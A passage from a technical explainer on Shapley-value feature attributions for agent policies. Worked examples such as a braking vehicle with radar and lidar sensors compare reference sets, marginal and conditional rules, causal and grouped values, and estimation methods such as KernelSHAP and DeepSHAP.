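The choice of *g* affects only the second part, which is zero when *g* = *m*. In the braking example, suppose the only known input is that an obstacle is close. The true probabilities are 0.55, 0.65, 0.85 and 0.95, and their average, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.70. Predicting 0.70 gives a mean squared error of 0.0225, and predicting 0.60 raises it to 0.0325. Beechey and colleagues prove the same result for the mean of a continuous action.

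The conditional rule has a clear meaning because the difference between *v(C)* and the agent's actual output shows how much an observer loses by not knowing the remaining inputs. When the inputs are independent, the marginal rule produces the same averages, so it has the same justification.

The argument depends on squaring the errors. If we minimised the average absolute error instead, the best answer for a close obstacle would be the median, 0.65. The result also doesn't predict what the vehicle would do if its road sensor failed, because the policy would then respond to whatever reading the failed sensor sent, perhaps a constant zero.

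### How the reference set can reverse a ranking

Suppose an engineer wants to know why the vehicle braked so readily in this state, given that an obstacle was close. The relevant comparison is with other states in which an obstacle is close, so the engineer restricts the reference set to those. The policy, the state and the replacement rule don't change. The characteristic function becomes:

| Other known inputs | Battery unknown | Battery known |
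|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| O | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| W | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| O and W | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The starting probability is now 0.70 instead of 0.20, because the vehicle brakes with that average probability when an obstacle is close. Learning that an obstacle is close adds nothing, since this is true of every state in the reference set. The scores under the two reference sets are:

| Input | All visited states | States with a close obstacle |
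|---|---|---|
| Close obstacle (O) | 0.55 | 0 |
| Wet road (W) | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Low battery (B) | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Sum | 0.65 | 0.15 |

The obstacle drops from first to last in the ranking by size. Both rankings are correct. The first explains why the vehicle braked more readily than it does on average, while the second explains why it braked more readily than it usually does near obstacles, which is mainly because the road was wet.

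*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) proves that, under the marginal rule, an input's Shapley value is the average of the values it would get if each state in the reference set served in turn as the fixed baseline. The obstacle reading scores 0 against any state that also has a close obstacle, because the two readings are the same, and it scores 0.66 on average against the other states. Five sixths of the visited states have no close obstacle, so its overall score is 5/6 × 0.66 = 0.55. The score changes when the reference set is restricted because the restriction removes all the comparisons in which the obstacle mattered.

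The ranking can also change without anyone selecting states on purpose. Suppose the vehicle moves to denser traffic, where an obstacle is close in a share *q* of the states it visits, and nothing else changes:

$$\phi_O=0.66\,(1-q)\qquad \phi_W=0.14+0.06\,q$$

When obstacles are close half the time, the obstacle scores 0.33 and the wet road 0.17. When they are close more than about 72% of the time, the wet road ranks first, even though the policy responds to every state the same way.

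An input with a common value therefore tends to receive little credit, even when the decision depends on it. Merrick and Taly illustrate this with a system that recommends an applicant for a removals job only if the person is male and a good lifter. Of the applicants, 90% are male and 50% are good lifters. If an analyst draws the two replacement values independently from these proportions, a successful applicant's sex scores 0.075 and his lifting ability 0.475. If the analyst gives every possible value equal weight, each input scores 0.375. An auditor looking for discrimination could easily mistake the 0.075 for evidence that sex matters little to the decision.

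Giving every value in an input's range equal weight can also distort the ranking. Merrick and Taly scored the inputs to an income model's prediction for one person in two ways, using the same census data. When they drew reference values from the data, marital status had the largest score, −0.10. When they drew values uniformly from each input's range, capital gains had by far the largest score, −0.79. The person had no capital gains, like more than 90% of the people in the data, but almost every uniform draw included some. Comparing a vehicle's speed with every speed its sensor can register, including many at which it never travels, would be the same kind of mistake.

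### Choosing the comparison on purpose

Merrick and Taly conclude that whoever asks for an explanation should choose the reference set deliberately. They draw on psychology research that found people explain surprising events by contrasting them with normal ones. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* relies on similar research. If grading software gives an essay a B+, for example, Merrick and Taly suggest comparing that essay with those that received an A−, the next grade up, rather than with every essay submitted.

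In one example, a loan model had rejected a borrower with a high income. When the borrower was compared with all applications, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had a Shapley value of 0.00 to two decimal places. Against accepted applications only, their values were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts ranked first in both comparisons, with a value of 0.10 in the first and 0.11 in the second.

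Averaging over a broad reference set can also hide the influence of an input that raises the output relative to some states and lowers it relative to others. In a model that predicts bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had an average score of only about 3 rentals for a prediction of 210, but it had the largest absolute score in more than 60% of the comparisons with individual reference states. Merrick and Taly recommend checking how widely the individual scores vary before relying on the average.

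An analyst who can choose the comparison states can easily produce a convenient ranking. A manufacturer that wanted to draw attention away from a faulty obstacle detector could compare its vehicle's decision only with states in which the detector reported an obstacle, and the detector would score zero. One safeguard is to publish the scores for all visited states alongside those for any narrower set. At a minimum, readers need to know which comparison the analyst made.

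### What a report must state

*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the 2026 survey mentioned earlier, proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that score a model's inputs. Its authors offer the checklist as a proposal and not as an agreed standard. Applied to the braking decision, it would require roughly the following:

| Checklist item | What to state for the braking decision |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | The version of the policy, the state, and that the output is the probability of braking |
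| 2. Inputs and display | Three separate inputs, with signs kept and no rescaling or cut-off |
| 3. Reference set | All visited states, or only those with a close obstacle |
| 4. Characteristic function | The marginal rule, which matches the conditional rule here because the inputs are independent |
| 5. Coalitions or sampling design | All eight coalitions |
| 6. Axioms | Efficiency, linearity, symmetry and nullity, for the game that the items above define |
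| 7. Approximation | None; otherwise the number of samples, the random seeds and the uncertainty |
| 8. Sanity checks | Whether the scores change when random numbers replace the network's parameters |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | How well the scores match the policy's behaviour, and how much they vary between similar states |
| 10. Known failure modes | Any that apply, such as correlated inputs |

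Among items 1 to 7, the two braking rankings would differ only in their entries for item 3. For an agent, this item needs more detail than the checklist requires, because the reference set depends on the policy and its surroundings. A useful entry would specify which version of the policy generated the states, where and for how long it ran, whether it was still exploring at random, and which states the analyst left out.

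## Dividing one decision among correlated inputs

The marginal and conditional rules gave the same scores in the braking example because its inputs were independent. In a real vehicle, the inputs are usually correlated. For example, two sensors pointed at the same stretch of road give similar readings, and roads tend to be icy when the temperature is below freezing. The two rules can then rank the inputs behind a single decision differently, and researchers disagree about which rule to use.

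### Two sensors that always agree

Suppose a vehicle has two inputs, one from a radar and one from a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Each input is 1 if the sensor reports an obstacle and 0 if it doesn't. The sensors always agree, and they report an obstacle in 20% of the states the vehicle visits. Both now report an obstacle, and the vehicle brakes. It never brakes when both report a clear road.

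At least four policies would produce this behaviour. The vehicle could follow the radar and ignore the lidar, or follow the lidar and ignore the radar. It could also brake only if both sensors report an obstacle, or brake if either does. These policies act identically in every state that occurs. They differ only in what the vehicle would do if the sensors disagreed:

| Policy | Only the radar reports an obstacle | Only the lidar reports an obstacle |
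|---|---|---|
| Radar only | Brakes | Doesn't brake |
| Lidar only | Doesn't brake | Brakes |
| Brake if both | Doesn't brake | Doesn't brake |
| Brake if either | Brakes | Brakes |

The conditional rule averages over states that agree with the known inputs. With neither reading known, the average is 0.2, because the vehicle brakes in 20% of all states. With only the radar reading known, the average covers the states in which the radar reports an obstacle. The lidar reports one in all of them too, and the vehicle always brakes, so the value is 1. It is also 1 when only the lidar reading is known and when both are. The two possible orders give:

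$$\phi_{\text{radar}}=\tfrac12(1-0.2)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.4\qquad \phi_{\text{lidar}}=\tfrac12(1-0.2)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.4$$

This calculation uses only states that occur, so the scores are 0.4 and 0.4 for all four policies.

The marginal rule keeps the known reading and draws the unknown one independently from the reference set. If the radar is known to report an obstacle, 20% of draws give a lidar reading of 1 and 80% give 0, so the rule has to evaluate the policy on inputs where the sensors disagree. When neither reading is known, the rule draws both from the same state, so they agree and the baseline is 0.2 for every policy.

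| Policy | Neither known | Radar known | Lidar known | Both known | Radar's score | Lidar's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar only | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | ½(0.8) + ½(0.8) = 0.8 | ½(0) + ½(0) = 0 |
| Lidar only | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | ½(0) + ½(0) = 0 | ½(0.8) + ½(0.8) = 0.8 |
| Brake if both | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | ½(0) + ½(0.8) = 0.4 | ½(0) + ½(0.8) = 0.4 |
| Brake if either | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½(0.8) + ½(0) = 0.4 | ½(0.8) + ½(0) = 0.4 |

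The marginal and conditional scores match for two of the policies, so *Local Additive Feature Attribution* is wrong to claim that the two rules give different Shapley values whenever the inputs are dependent.

The four policies are special cases of a more general one. Let *a* be the probability of braking when only the radar reports an obstacle, and *b* the probability when only the lidar does. The marginal scores are then:

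$$\phi_{\text{radar}}=0.4\,(1+a-b)\qquad \phi_{\text{lidar}}=0.4\,(1-a+b)$$

The radar's score could be anything from 0 to 0.8 without changing the vehicle's driving record, so the record cannot show how to divide the credit. To find *a* and *b*, an engineer would have to feed the network contradictory readings or calculate the two values from its parameters. These values matter when a sensor fails. If the lidar stopped working and kept reporting a clear road, a vehicle that follows the radar would still brake for an obstacle, while one that brakes only when both sensors detect an obstacle would drive into it.

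The marginal scores also depend on drawing the unknown readings jointly. If an analyst drew them independently, the policy that requires both reports would have a baseline of 0.04, and each sensor would score 0.48. The policy that requires either report would have a baseline of 0.36, and each sensor would score 0.32. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* gives a similar example, in which independent draws lower the baseline from 0.5 to 0.25. Independent draws distinguish the two policies, but the baselines no longer match the vehicle's real braking rate of 20%.

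### Sensors that sometimes disagree

The conditional rule gives the two sensors similar scores even when the driving record shows which one the vehicle follows. Suppose each sensor reports an obstacle in 20% of states, the two disagree in 2%, with each one reporting an obstacle alone in 1%, and the vehicle follows the radar. A long enough record would make this obvious, because the vehicle brakes whenever the radar alone reports an obstacle and never when the lidar alone does.

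When the lidar reports an obstacle, the radar now does so 95% of the time, so the value with only the lidar reading known is 0.95. The conditional scores are:

$$\phi_{\text{radar}}=\tfrac12(0.8)+\tfrac12(0.05)=0.425\qquad \phi_{\text{lidar}}=\tfrac12(0.75)+\tfrac12(0)=0.375$$

The marginal scores are still 0.8 and 0. The conditional rule gives the lidar nearly half the credit because its reading predicts the vehicle's behaviour nearly as well as the radar's does.

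### Two readings on one road sign

The same problem arises in the road-sign vehicle example from Beechey and colleagues, where the inputs measure different things. The vehicle visits its two junctions equally often. Their signs read "right, 10 miles" and "left, 2 miles", so either the direction or the distance alone identifies the correct turn.

At the first junction, the conditional rule gives a 0.5 probability of turning right when neither reading is known, and a probability of 1 when at least one is. Each reading therefore scores ½(0.5) + ½(0) = 0.25. These scores match those of Beechey and colleagues' Agent B, the vehicle that needs only one of the readings. The scores for Agent A, the vehicle that ignores the distance, were 0.5 and 0.

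The marginal rule reproduces Agent A's scores if the policy uses only the direction. When only the distance is known, the direction drawn from the reference set is "right" half the time, so the probability of turning right stays at 0.5 and the distance gets no credit. The conditional rule would give the distance 0.25 even if that input had no effect on the vehicle's steering.

Scores for the return disagree in the same way. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the vehicle off the map. The direction scores 5 and the distance 0 for Agent A, while each scores 2.5 for Agent B. At the first junction, both readings score 0 for both agents because the routes to the left and right are equally long.

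A sign that reads "left, 10 miles" is possible, but this route doesn't have one. Suppose the route had a third junction with that sign, and the vehicle visited all three equally often. A distance of 10 miles would no longer determine the turn, and the conditional scores at the first junction, which were tied, would become 7/12 for the direction and 1/12 for the distance. Collecting more varied states is a useful first step when inputs are correlated only because of where the agent has been, but it won't help with sensors that can never disagree, such as the radar and lidar.

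### Whether an unused input should get credit

Supporters of the marginal rule argue that an input the policy never uses should score zero. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, take a function that returns the first of two inputs and ignores the second. The inputs are always equal, and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the output exceeds its average by 0.5, and the conditional rule gives 0.25 to each input, including the one the function ignores.

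This is consistent with the nullity axiom, because the axiom applies to the characteristic function, not the policy. Under the conditional rule, learning the second input changes the characteristic function's value because it reveals the first. The Shapley values are correct for the game defined by that function, but they don't show which inputs the policy uses.

Janzing and colleagues justify the marginal rule with a causal argument. The radar and lidar readings agree because the same obstacle causes both. Inside the computer, however, the readings are separate numbers, and each can affect the output only through the policy. Overwriting the radar reading doesn't change the lidar reading. To find the effect of the radar reading, the analyst should therefore set it and draw the lidar reading from its usual distribution, as the marginal rule does. Setting the known inputs removes the dependence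 between them and the unknown inputs, but not any dependence among the unknown inputs, so the rule draws the unknown inputs jointly. The argument doesn't require knowing how the inputs affect one another in the world.

Their experiments show that the rules disagree, but add little to this argument because they don't show which rule is right. They built linear models from simulated data and from smartphone recordings of people's movements, then compared each input's scores with its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. The marginal scores came closer to this product, but in a linear model the product is the marginal Shapley value, so any gap between them could only be sampling error.

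The conditional rule can even rank an unused input above the only input the model uses. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the scores for a linear model with coefficients *β*<sub>1</sub> and *β*<sub>2</sub>, where each input has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is *ρ*:

$$\phi_1=\beta_1x_1+\tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2)\qquad \phi_2=\beta_2x_2+\tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_1x_2-\beta_2x_1)$$

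Suppose the inputs are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9 and the output is the second input, so *β*<sub>1</sub> = 0 and *β*<sub>2</sub> = 1. With typical readings of 1.5 and 1.2, the unused input scores 0.675 and the used one 0.525. An observer who knew only the first reading would expect the second to be 1.35, and learning that it is 1.2 would lower the estimate slightly. The unused input gets credit for raising the estimate from 0 to 1.35 whenever it becomes known first. The marginal scores are 0 for the unused input and 1.2 for the used one.

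Trained models show the same effect. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* describes a linear model of diabetes progression that uses only three of its ten inputs, yet the conditional rule gives the other seven nonzero scores. Chen and colleagues describe a mortality model that doesn't use body mass index. The conditional rule still gives body mass index a high score because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model does use.

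Supporters of the conditional rule can reply that its scores correctly describe how much information each input carries about the output. Chen and colleagues note that these scores might help an auditor detect a model that relies on a protected characteristic, such as sex, through correlated inputs. However, the same scores could lead an auditor to accuse a developer of using a characteristic that the model ignores, as *The many Shapley values for model explanation* warns. An auditor would need both the conditional and marginal scores to tell these cases apart. A high conditional score with a marginal score near zero would suggest that the model relies on correlated inputs.

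Beechey and colleagues reply instead that a guarantee of zero for unused inputs has little practical value, because trained networks tend to use every available input to some degree. This is a fair point about exact zeros, but it doesn't justify giving equal credit to heavily used and barely used inputs. If a network responds strongly to the radar and very weakly to the lidar, an engineer will want a ranking that reflects the difference.

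Rozenfeld makes the stronger claim that the conditional rule treats correlation as causation. With two inputs, the conditional scores equal the average of two sets of scores, one calculated on the assumption that the first input causes the second and the other on the reverse assumption. For the radar and lidar, the first set would be 0.8 and 0 and the second 0 and 0.8, which average to 0.4 for each input. Neither assumption is true, since an obstacle causes both readings.

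The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. With two inputs, each Shapley value is an average over the two orders in which the inputs can become known. Someone who learns the lidar reading can reasonably revise a forecast of the vehicle's behaviour without believing that the lidar controls the radar. An analyst who uses the conditional rule makes a causal mistake only if they present its scores as causal effects.

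### States that cannot occur

The main objection to the marginal rule is that it evaluates the policy on impossible combinations of inputs, states that never occur. Beechey and colleagues cite Frye and colleagues (2020) for this objection. According to Rozenfeld, researchers who prefer the conditional rule include Frye and colleagues and Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021). Rozenfeld, who defends the marginal rule, gives the example of a model whose inputs are a person's age and whether they have a driving licence. Replacing one input without regard to the other can produce someone who has a licence but is too young to hold one.

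Beechey and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret a policy's response to a state that has no meaning. In the formulas for the radar and lidar, the division of credit depends entirely on *a* and *b*, the braking probabilities when the sensors disagree. Training never tested those responses, so they may be accidents of the network's initial parameters. Two engineers could train the same network from different initial parameters on the same data and get vehicles that drive identically, with the radar scoring 0.7 in one and 0.1 in the other.

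A braking probability must lie between 0 and 1, which limits how much an impossible state can distort the scores. An output without such limits, such as an estimated return, could be far off in an impossible state. One sensor would then have a very large positive score and the other a very large negative one, and the two would still add up to the correct total. A developer could also train the network to respond to impossible states in ways that produce convenient scores, without changing how the vehicle drives.

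Rozenfeld replies that analysts can often reduce these practical difficulties, which come from sparse data or poor extrapolation, whereas the conditional rule is wrong in principle. This reply works for rare combinations of inputs, which an engineer could add to the training data. It is less convincing for impossible combinations, such as a child with a driving licence, because there is no correct response for the model to learn.

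The objection that Shapley values test the policy on impossible states is weaker for sensors. Radar and lidar can't disagree while both work, but a fault in either would make them disagree. The policy's response to that disagreement shows how the vehicle would behave in an emergency, which an engineer has good reason to want to know. The objection is more serious when the policy could never receive the inputs than when it could receive them but they could not match the world.

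*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a compromise called JBshap. JBshap fills in unknown inputs from a fixed baseline, then multiplies the policy's output in the resulting state by that state's probability, so impossible states contribute nothing. An input the policy doesn't use is guaranteed a score of zero only if changing it also leaves the state's probability unchanged.

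With a clear road as the baseline, the value in the radar and lidar example is zero when neither reading is known, because the vehicle doesn't brake, and zero when only one is known, because the sensors never disagree. When both are known, the value is 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, so each sensor scores 0.1 under all four policies. The compromise removes the impossible states but, like the conditional rule, doesn't show which sensor the vehicle follows. It also makes the total depend on how common the state is, so the inputs to a decision in a rare emergency would get very small scores.

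*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, the 2020 critique mentioned earlier, gives objections to both rules and reasons to doubt that Shapley values are a suitable measure of importance at all. Chen and colleagues respond that correlated inputs also cause problems for many other methods. Even in a linear regression, different sets of coefficients can predict equally well when the inputs are strongly correlated, so the coefficients don't establish which input matters.

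Rozenfeld also describes a 2020 proposal to use the marginal rule to explain the model and the conditional rule to explore relationships in the data. This seems the most sensible position. The marginal rule is better for showing which inputs the agent uses, because the conditional rule can't distinguish a vehicle that follows its radar from one that follows its lidar. But an analyst who uses it should check how often the marginal rule creates states the agent could never receive.

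### Scoring correlated inputs as a group

An analyst can avoid dividing the credit between two sensors by treating them as one player, so that their readings are always known or unknown together. The calculation then never combines readings from the two sensors that could not occur together. In the radar and lidar example, the pair scores 0.8 under both rules and all four policies.

Grouping can also correct a distorted ranking. Suppose a policy applies 5 kilonewtons of braking force if the radar reports an obstacle, plus 6 kilonewtons if the vehicle is on a steep descent, and ignores the lidar. The two sensors agree, as before. Descents make up half the states and are independent of obstacles. The vehicle is approaching an obstacle on a descent, so it brakes with 11 kilonewtons, compared with an average of 4.

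| Method | Radar | Lidar | Descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal rule | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Conditional rule | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Sensors grouped, either rule | 4 for the pair | – | 3 |

Under the conditional rule, the descent ranks first only because two inputs share the credit for the obstacle. A third sensor that always agreed with them would reduce each share to 1.33, although the vehicle would brake as before. An analyst who explained the decision using only the high-scoring inputs might then leave out every sensor that detected the obstacle.

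When two sensors are scored as a pair, the score does not show which one the vehicle follows. Someone also has to decide which inputs belong in each group. This is easy for two copies of a measurement but much harder for speed, distance and visibility, which are all somewhat correlated.

A group's score isn't always the sum of its members' separate scores. In a parliament with parties of 49, 49 and 2 seats, each party has a Shapley value of 1/3. If the two large parties merge, the new party can pass every vote alone and has a value of 1, more than the 2/3 that the two parties had between them. The small party's value falls from 1/3 to 0, although it still has 2 seats. An analyst can therefore change a ranking just by grouping the inputs differently.

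The Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, keeps the groups but also scores each member. It averages only over orders in which the members of a group become known consecutively. If the two large parties, A and B, form a group, four orders remain: ABC, BAC, CAB and CBA. The second party to join still turns a failing vote into a passing one. A and B each come second in two of the four orders, so each scores 1/2 and C scores 0. The members' scores always add up to what the group would score as a single player.

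This restriction can greatly reduce computation. Ten inputs can become known in 3,628,800 orders, but if they form five pairs, only 3,840 of those orders keep every pair together. However, the restriction also weakens symmetry. In the original parliament, all three parties make the same difference to every coalition, but they no longer all get the same score.

The Owen value doesn't settle which replacement rule to use. Dividing the pair's credit between the radar and the lidar still requires a value for the coalition that contains only one of them. In the two-sensor example, the scores are the same as before: 0.4 each under the conditional rule, and 0.8 for the radar and 0 for the lidar under the marginal rule if the vehicle follows the radar. The Owen value is mainly useful for reporting group and member scores that add up correctly.

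### Causes among the inputs

Critics of the marginal rule argue that it misses part of the explanation when inputs are correlated because one causes another. As *Socioeconomic disparities and COVID-19* (2022) explains, the rule counts only direct effects, so it ignores an underlying cause that acts mainly through other inputs.

Suppose a vehicle has a thermometer that shows whether it is freezing and a sensor that detects ice. It is freezing in 20% of states, the road is icy exactly when it is freezing, and the vehicle slows down only when it detects ice. When the road is icy, the marginal rule assigns 0.8 to the ice sensor and 0 to the thermometer. These values correctly describe the policy, but someone asking why the vehicle slowed down might reasonably want to know that it was freezing.

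*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses a characteristic function in which setting an input also changes the inputs it causes. Setting the temperature to freezing produces ice, but putting ice on the road doesn't change the temperature. Each score measures an input's total effect, and can be split into a direct part and an indirect part that acts through other inputs. If the vehicle responds to ice, setting either input raises the probability of slowing down from 0.2 to 1, so each scores 0.4. The temperature's score is entirely indirect. If the vehicle responds to the thermometer, setting the ice doesn't change that probability, so the temperature scores 0.8 and the ice scores 0.

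Asymmetric Shapley values keep the conditional rule but average only over orders in which causes become known before their effects. Here only one order remains:

$$\phi_{\text{freezing}}=v(\{\text{freezing}\})-v(\emptyset)=1-0.2=0.8$$

$$\phi_{\text{ice}}=v(\{\text{freezing, ice}\})-v(\{\text{freezing}\})=1-1=0$$

The temperature therefore gets all the credit, whichever input the vehicle responds to:

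| Method | Vehicle responds to ice: freezing, ice | Vehicle responds to thermometer: freezing, ice |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0, 0.8 | 0.8, 0 |
| Conditional | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 |
| Causal | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8, 0 |
| Asymmetric | 0.8, 0 | 0.8, 0 |

Asymmetric values are suited to tracing a decision back to its earliest cause, but they give up symmetry and would not show which sensor the vehicle follows. Causal values preserve more information about the policy, but they can still require impossible states. For example, putting ice on the road without changing the temperature usually creates ice in warm weather. A related method, Shapley Flow, assigns credit to the causal links between inputs instead of to the inputs.

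Neither causal nor asymmetric values resolve the radar and lidar example. An obstacle causes both readings, and neither reading causes the other. Setting one reading therefore leaves the other unchanged, so the causal values equal the marginal ones. Neither order of the two readings puts an effect before its cause, so the asymmetric values exclude neither order and equal the conditional ones.

Both methods need a diagram of which inputs cause which. Chen and colleagues consider this the methods' major drawback, because such diagrams are unknown in the vast majority of applications. Rozenfeld replies that methods that leave out causal knowledge still make assumptions about causes. The marginal rule, for example, gives the scores that would be correct if no input affected any other. The diagram may be easier to draw for a vehicle than for most applications, since engineers know that freezing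 weather causes ice and that a radar reading doesn't cause a lidar reading. It would be much harder to draw for an agent that trades shares using hundreds of economic indicators.

### Telling "both" from "either"

The marginal rule gives each sensor 0.4 whether the vehicle requires both reports to brake or only one, but the two policies respond differently when a sensor fails. If one sensor misses an obstacle, the vehicle that requires both reports doesn't brake, while the other vehicle does. If one sensor reports an obstacle that isn't there, only the vehicle that accepts either report brakes.

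An interaction score distinguishes them by measuring how much two inputs change the output together, beyond what each changes separately. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* gives a general definition, which for two inputs reduces to:

$$I_{ij}=v(\{i,j\})-v(\{i\})-v(\{j\})+v(\emptyset)$$

A positive score means that the inputs have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. A negative score means that they overlap, so learning one leaves less for the other to add. Under the marginal rule, the four policies give:

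| Policy | Effect of radar alone | Effect of lidar alone | Interaction | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar only | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8, 0 |
| Lidar only | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0, 0.8 |
| Brake if both | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4, 0.4 |
| Brake if either | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.4, 0.4 |

With two inputs, each input's Shapley value is its separate effect plus half the interaction. If the vehicle requires both reports, each sensor gets 0 + 0.4 = 0.4. If either report is enough, each gets 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The Shapley values therefore don't show whether the vehicle needs both reports or just one.

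Interaction scores also depend on the disputed choice of replacement rule. Under the conditional rule, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.2 = −0.8 for all four policies, so even the policies that use only one sensor look as if either report would be enough. Under the marginal rule, it is 0.8(1 − *a* − *b*), which depends on the same responses to disagreeing sensors as the Shapley values do. For just two sensors, reporting *a* and *b* directly would be simpler.

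With more than two inputs, the interaction between a pair can depend on which other inputs are known, so an analyst has to combine its values over many coalitions. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* mentions several methods that go beyond single-input scores, including the Shapley-Taylor interaction index, Faith-SHAP and n-Shapley values, so a report should name the one it uses. The number of scores also grows quickly, with 1,225 pairs for an agent with 50 inputs, and no ranking of single inputs can show all their interactions. An engineer might reasonably compute interaction scores only for strongly correlated inputs, such as two sensors that cover the same part of the road.

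## Estimating the values and their error

The earlier examples had two or three inputs, few enough to work through every coalition by hand. The Minesweeper agent's 16 inputs give 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 coalitions, and the value of each is an average over states. With a reference set of 1,000 states, explaining one decision would take about 65 million runs of the policy. In the experiments of *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, the practical limit for exact calculation was an agent with 15 inputs and just over 100,000 states. Chen and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard in general, so a fast exact method for every characteristic function is unlikely to exist. Analysts therefore estimate the values, and an estimate can rank the inputs wrongly even if every earlier choice was sound.

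### Sampling orders

Since a Shapley value is an average over orders of the inputs, an analyst can estimate it from a random sample of orders. For each one, the analyst starts with every input hidden, reveals them one at a time and records how much the output changes at each step. An input's estimated score is the average of its recorded changes. The estimate is unbiased: on average, it is neither too high nor too low. The changes within each order add up to the agent's output minus the baseline, so the estimated scores do too.

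An input's contribution varies between orders only when its effect depends on which other inputs are known. In the braking example, the obstacle contributes 0.50 in half of the orders and 0.60 in the other half, a standard deviation of 0.05. The low battery contributes −0.05 in every order, so one order gives its exact score.

Antithetic sampling, which pairs each order with its reverse, often reduces the error. If the obstacle comes before the wet road in one order, it comes after the wet road in the other, and the obstacle's two contributions average exactly 0.55. One pair gives the correct scores for all three inputs in this example because no interaction involves more than two of them. Chen and colleagues cite research in which this simple method performed nearly as well as the best of several more complicated ones.

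An analyst can also draw separate orders for each input. This roughly doubles the number of coalition values to compute, because neighbouring steps in an order no longer share them. However, it lets the analyst take more samples for inputs whose contributions vary widely and fewer for those whose estimates settle quickly.

### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP finds the same values by regression. It looks for scores that, when added up over the known inputs, come as close as possible to the output of every coalition:

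$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{0<|C|<n}w(|C|)\Bigl[v(C)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in C}\phi_i\Bigr]^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i\in F}\phi_i=v(F)-v(\emptyset)$$

$$w(k)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

The weight *w(k)* applies to coalitions of *k* inputs. With three inputs, it is 1/3 for coalitions of one and of two, so the braking example has six equally weighted errors:

| Known inputs | Change from the baseline | Sum of Shapley values |
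|---|---|---|
| O | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| W | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| B | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| O and W | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| O and B | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| W and B | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The squared errors add up to 0.0100, and no other way of dividing the 0.65 of credit gives a lower total. Moving 0.01 from the obstacle to the wet road, for example, would raise it to 0.0104. The method doesn't assume that the policy itself adds up its inputs. The fit is imperfect because the obstacle and the wet road interact, but these weights still make the best-fitting scores equal the Shapley values.

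To save computation, KernelSHAP fits the regression to a random sample of coalitions, drawn in proportion to their weights. With 16 inputs, almost a third of the sampled coalitions have just one input known or just one unknown. The estimates have a small bias that disappears as the sample grows, and Chen and colleagues report that it is negligible for moderate samples.

One study compared several sampling methods on tree-based models whose exact Shapley values could be computed. KernelSHAP converged fastest for models with 10 and 79 inputs when it paired each coalition with its complement. With 280 inputs, methods that sampled each input separately did better, probably because they spent fewer samples on inputs with little influence. Adding 100 irrelevant inputs to the smallest dataset also favoured these methods.

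### DeepSHAP and TalkToAgent

DeepSHAP avoids sampling coalitions by using the structure of a neural network. It computes scores for simple parts of the network, where they are easy to find, and combines them layer by layer. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, use it in a system that answers plain-language questions about a trained controller. Suppose that early layers *g* turn the inputs *y* into intermediate values *x*, and that later layers *f* turn *x* into the output of the whole network *h*. DeepSHAP converts each score into a multiplier, the credit per unit of difference from the average, and then applies a chain rule:

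$$m_{x_j\to f}=\frac{\phi_j(f,x)}{x_j-\mathbb{E}[x_j]}\qquad m_{y_k\to h}=\sum_j m_{y_k\to g_j}\,m_{x_j\to f}\qquad \phi_k=m_{y_k\to h}\,(y_k-\mathbb{E}[y_k])$$

This assumes that multipliers for the parts combine into the correct multiplier for the whole, which holds for linear layers but can fail elsewhere. For example, a controller might brake with a force of max(0, *O* + 2*W* − 2) + 0.2*O* kilonewtons, where *O* is 1 for a close obstacle and *W* is 1 for a wet road. Both are 0 in the baseline state. The force is 0.2 with only the obstacle known, 0 with only the wet road known and 1.2 with both, so the Shapley values are 0.7 for the obstacle and 0.5 for the road.

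DeepSHAP's common "Rescale" rule handles the hidden unit separately. The sum inside the unit rises from −2 to 1 and its output rises from 0 to 1, so the rule assigns a credit of 1/3 for each change of 1 in the sum. The obstacle's estimated score is 1/3 + 0.2 ≈ 0.53 and the road's is 2/3 ≈ 0.67. The total is still 1.2, but the ranking has reversed. Averaging over more reference states would not remove this kind of error.

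Kim and colleagues used DeepSHAP on a controller for four connected water tanks. The controller observes the four water levels and how far two of them are from their targets, and it sets the voltages of two pumps. In their example, the pump 1 voltage depended most on the second tank's distance from its target, and the pump 2 voltage depended most on the first tank's distance from its target.

Such explanations were assessed qualitatively. The system's reported accuracy of 97.5% measures how well it matched users' questions to the right explanation tool, not how accurate the scores were. Six inputs have only 64 coalitions, so checking the scores against an exact calculation would take little computation.

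### Trees that imitate the policy

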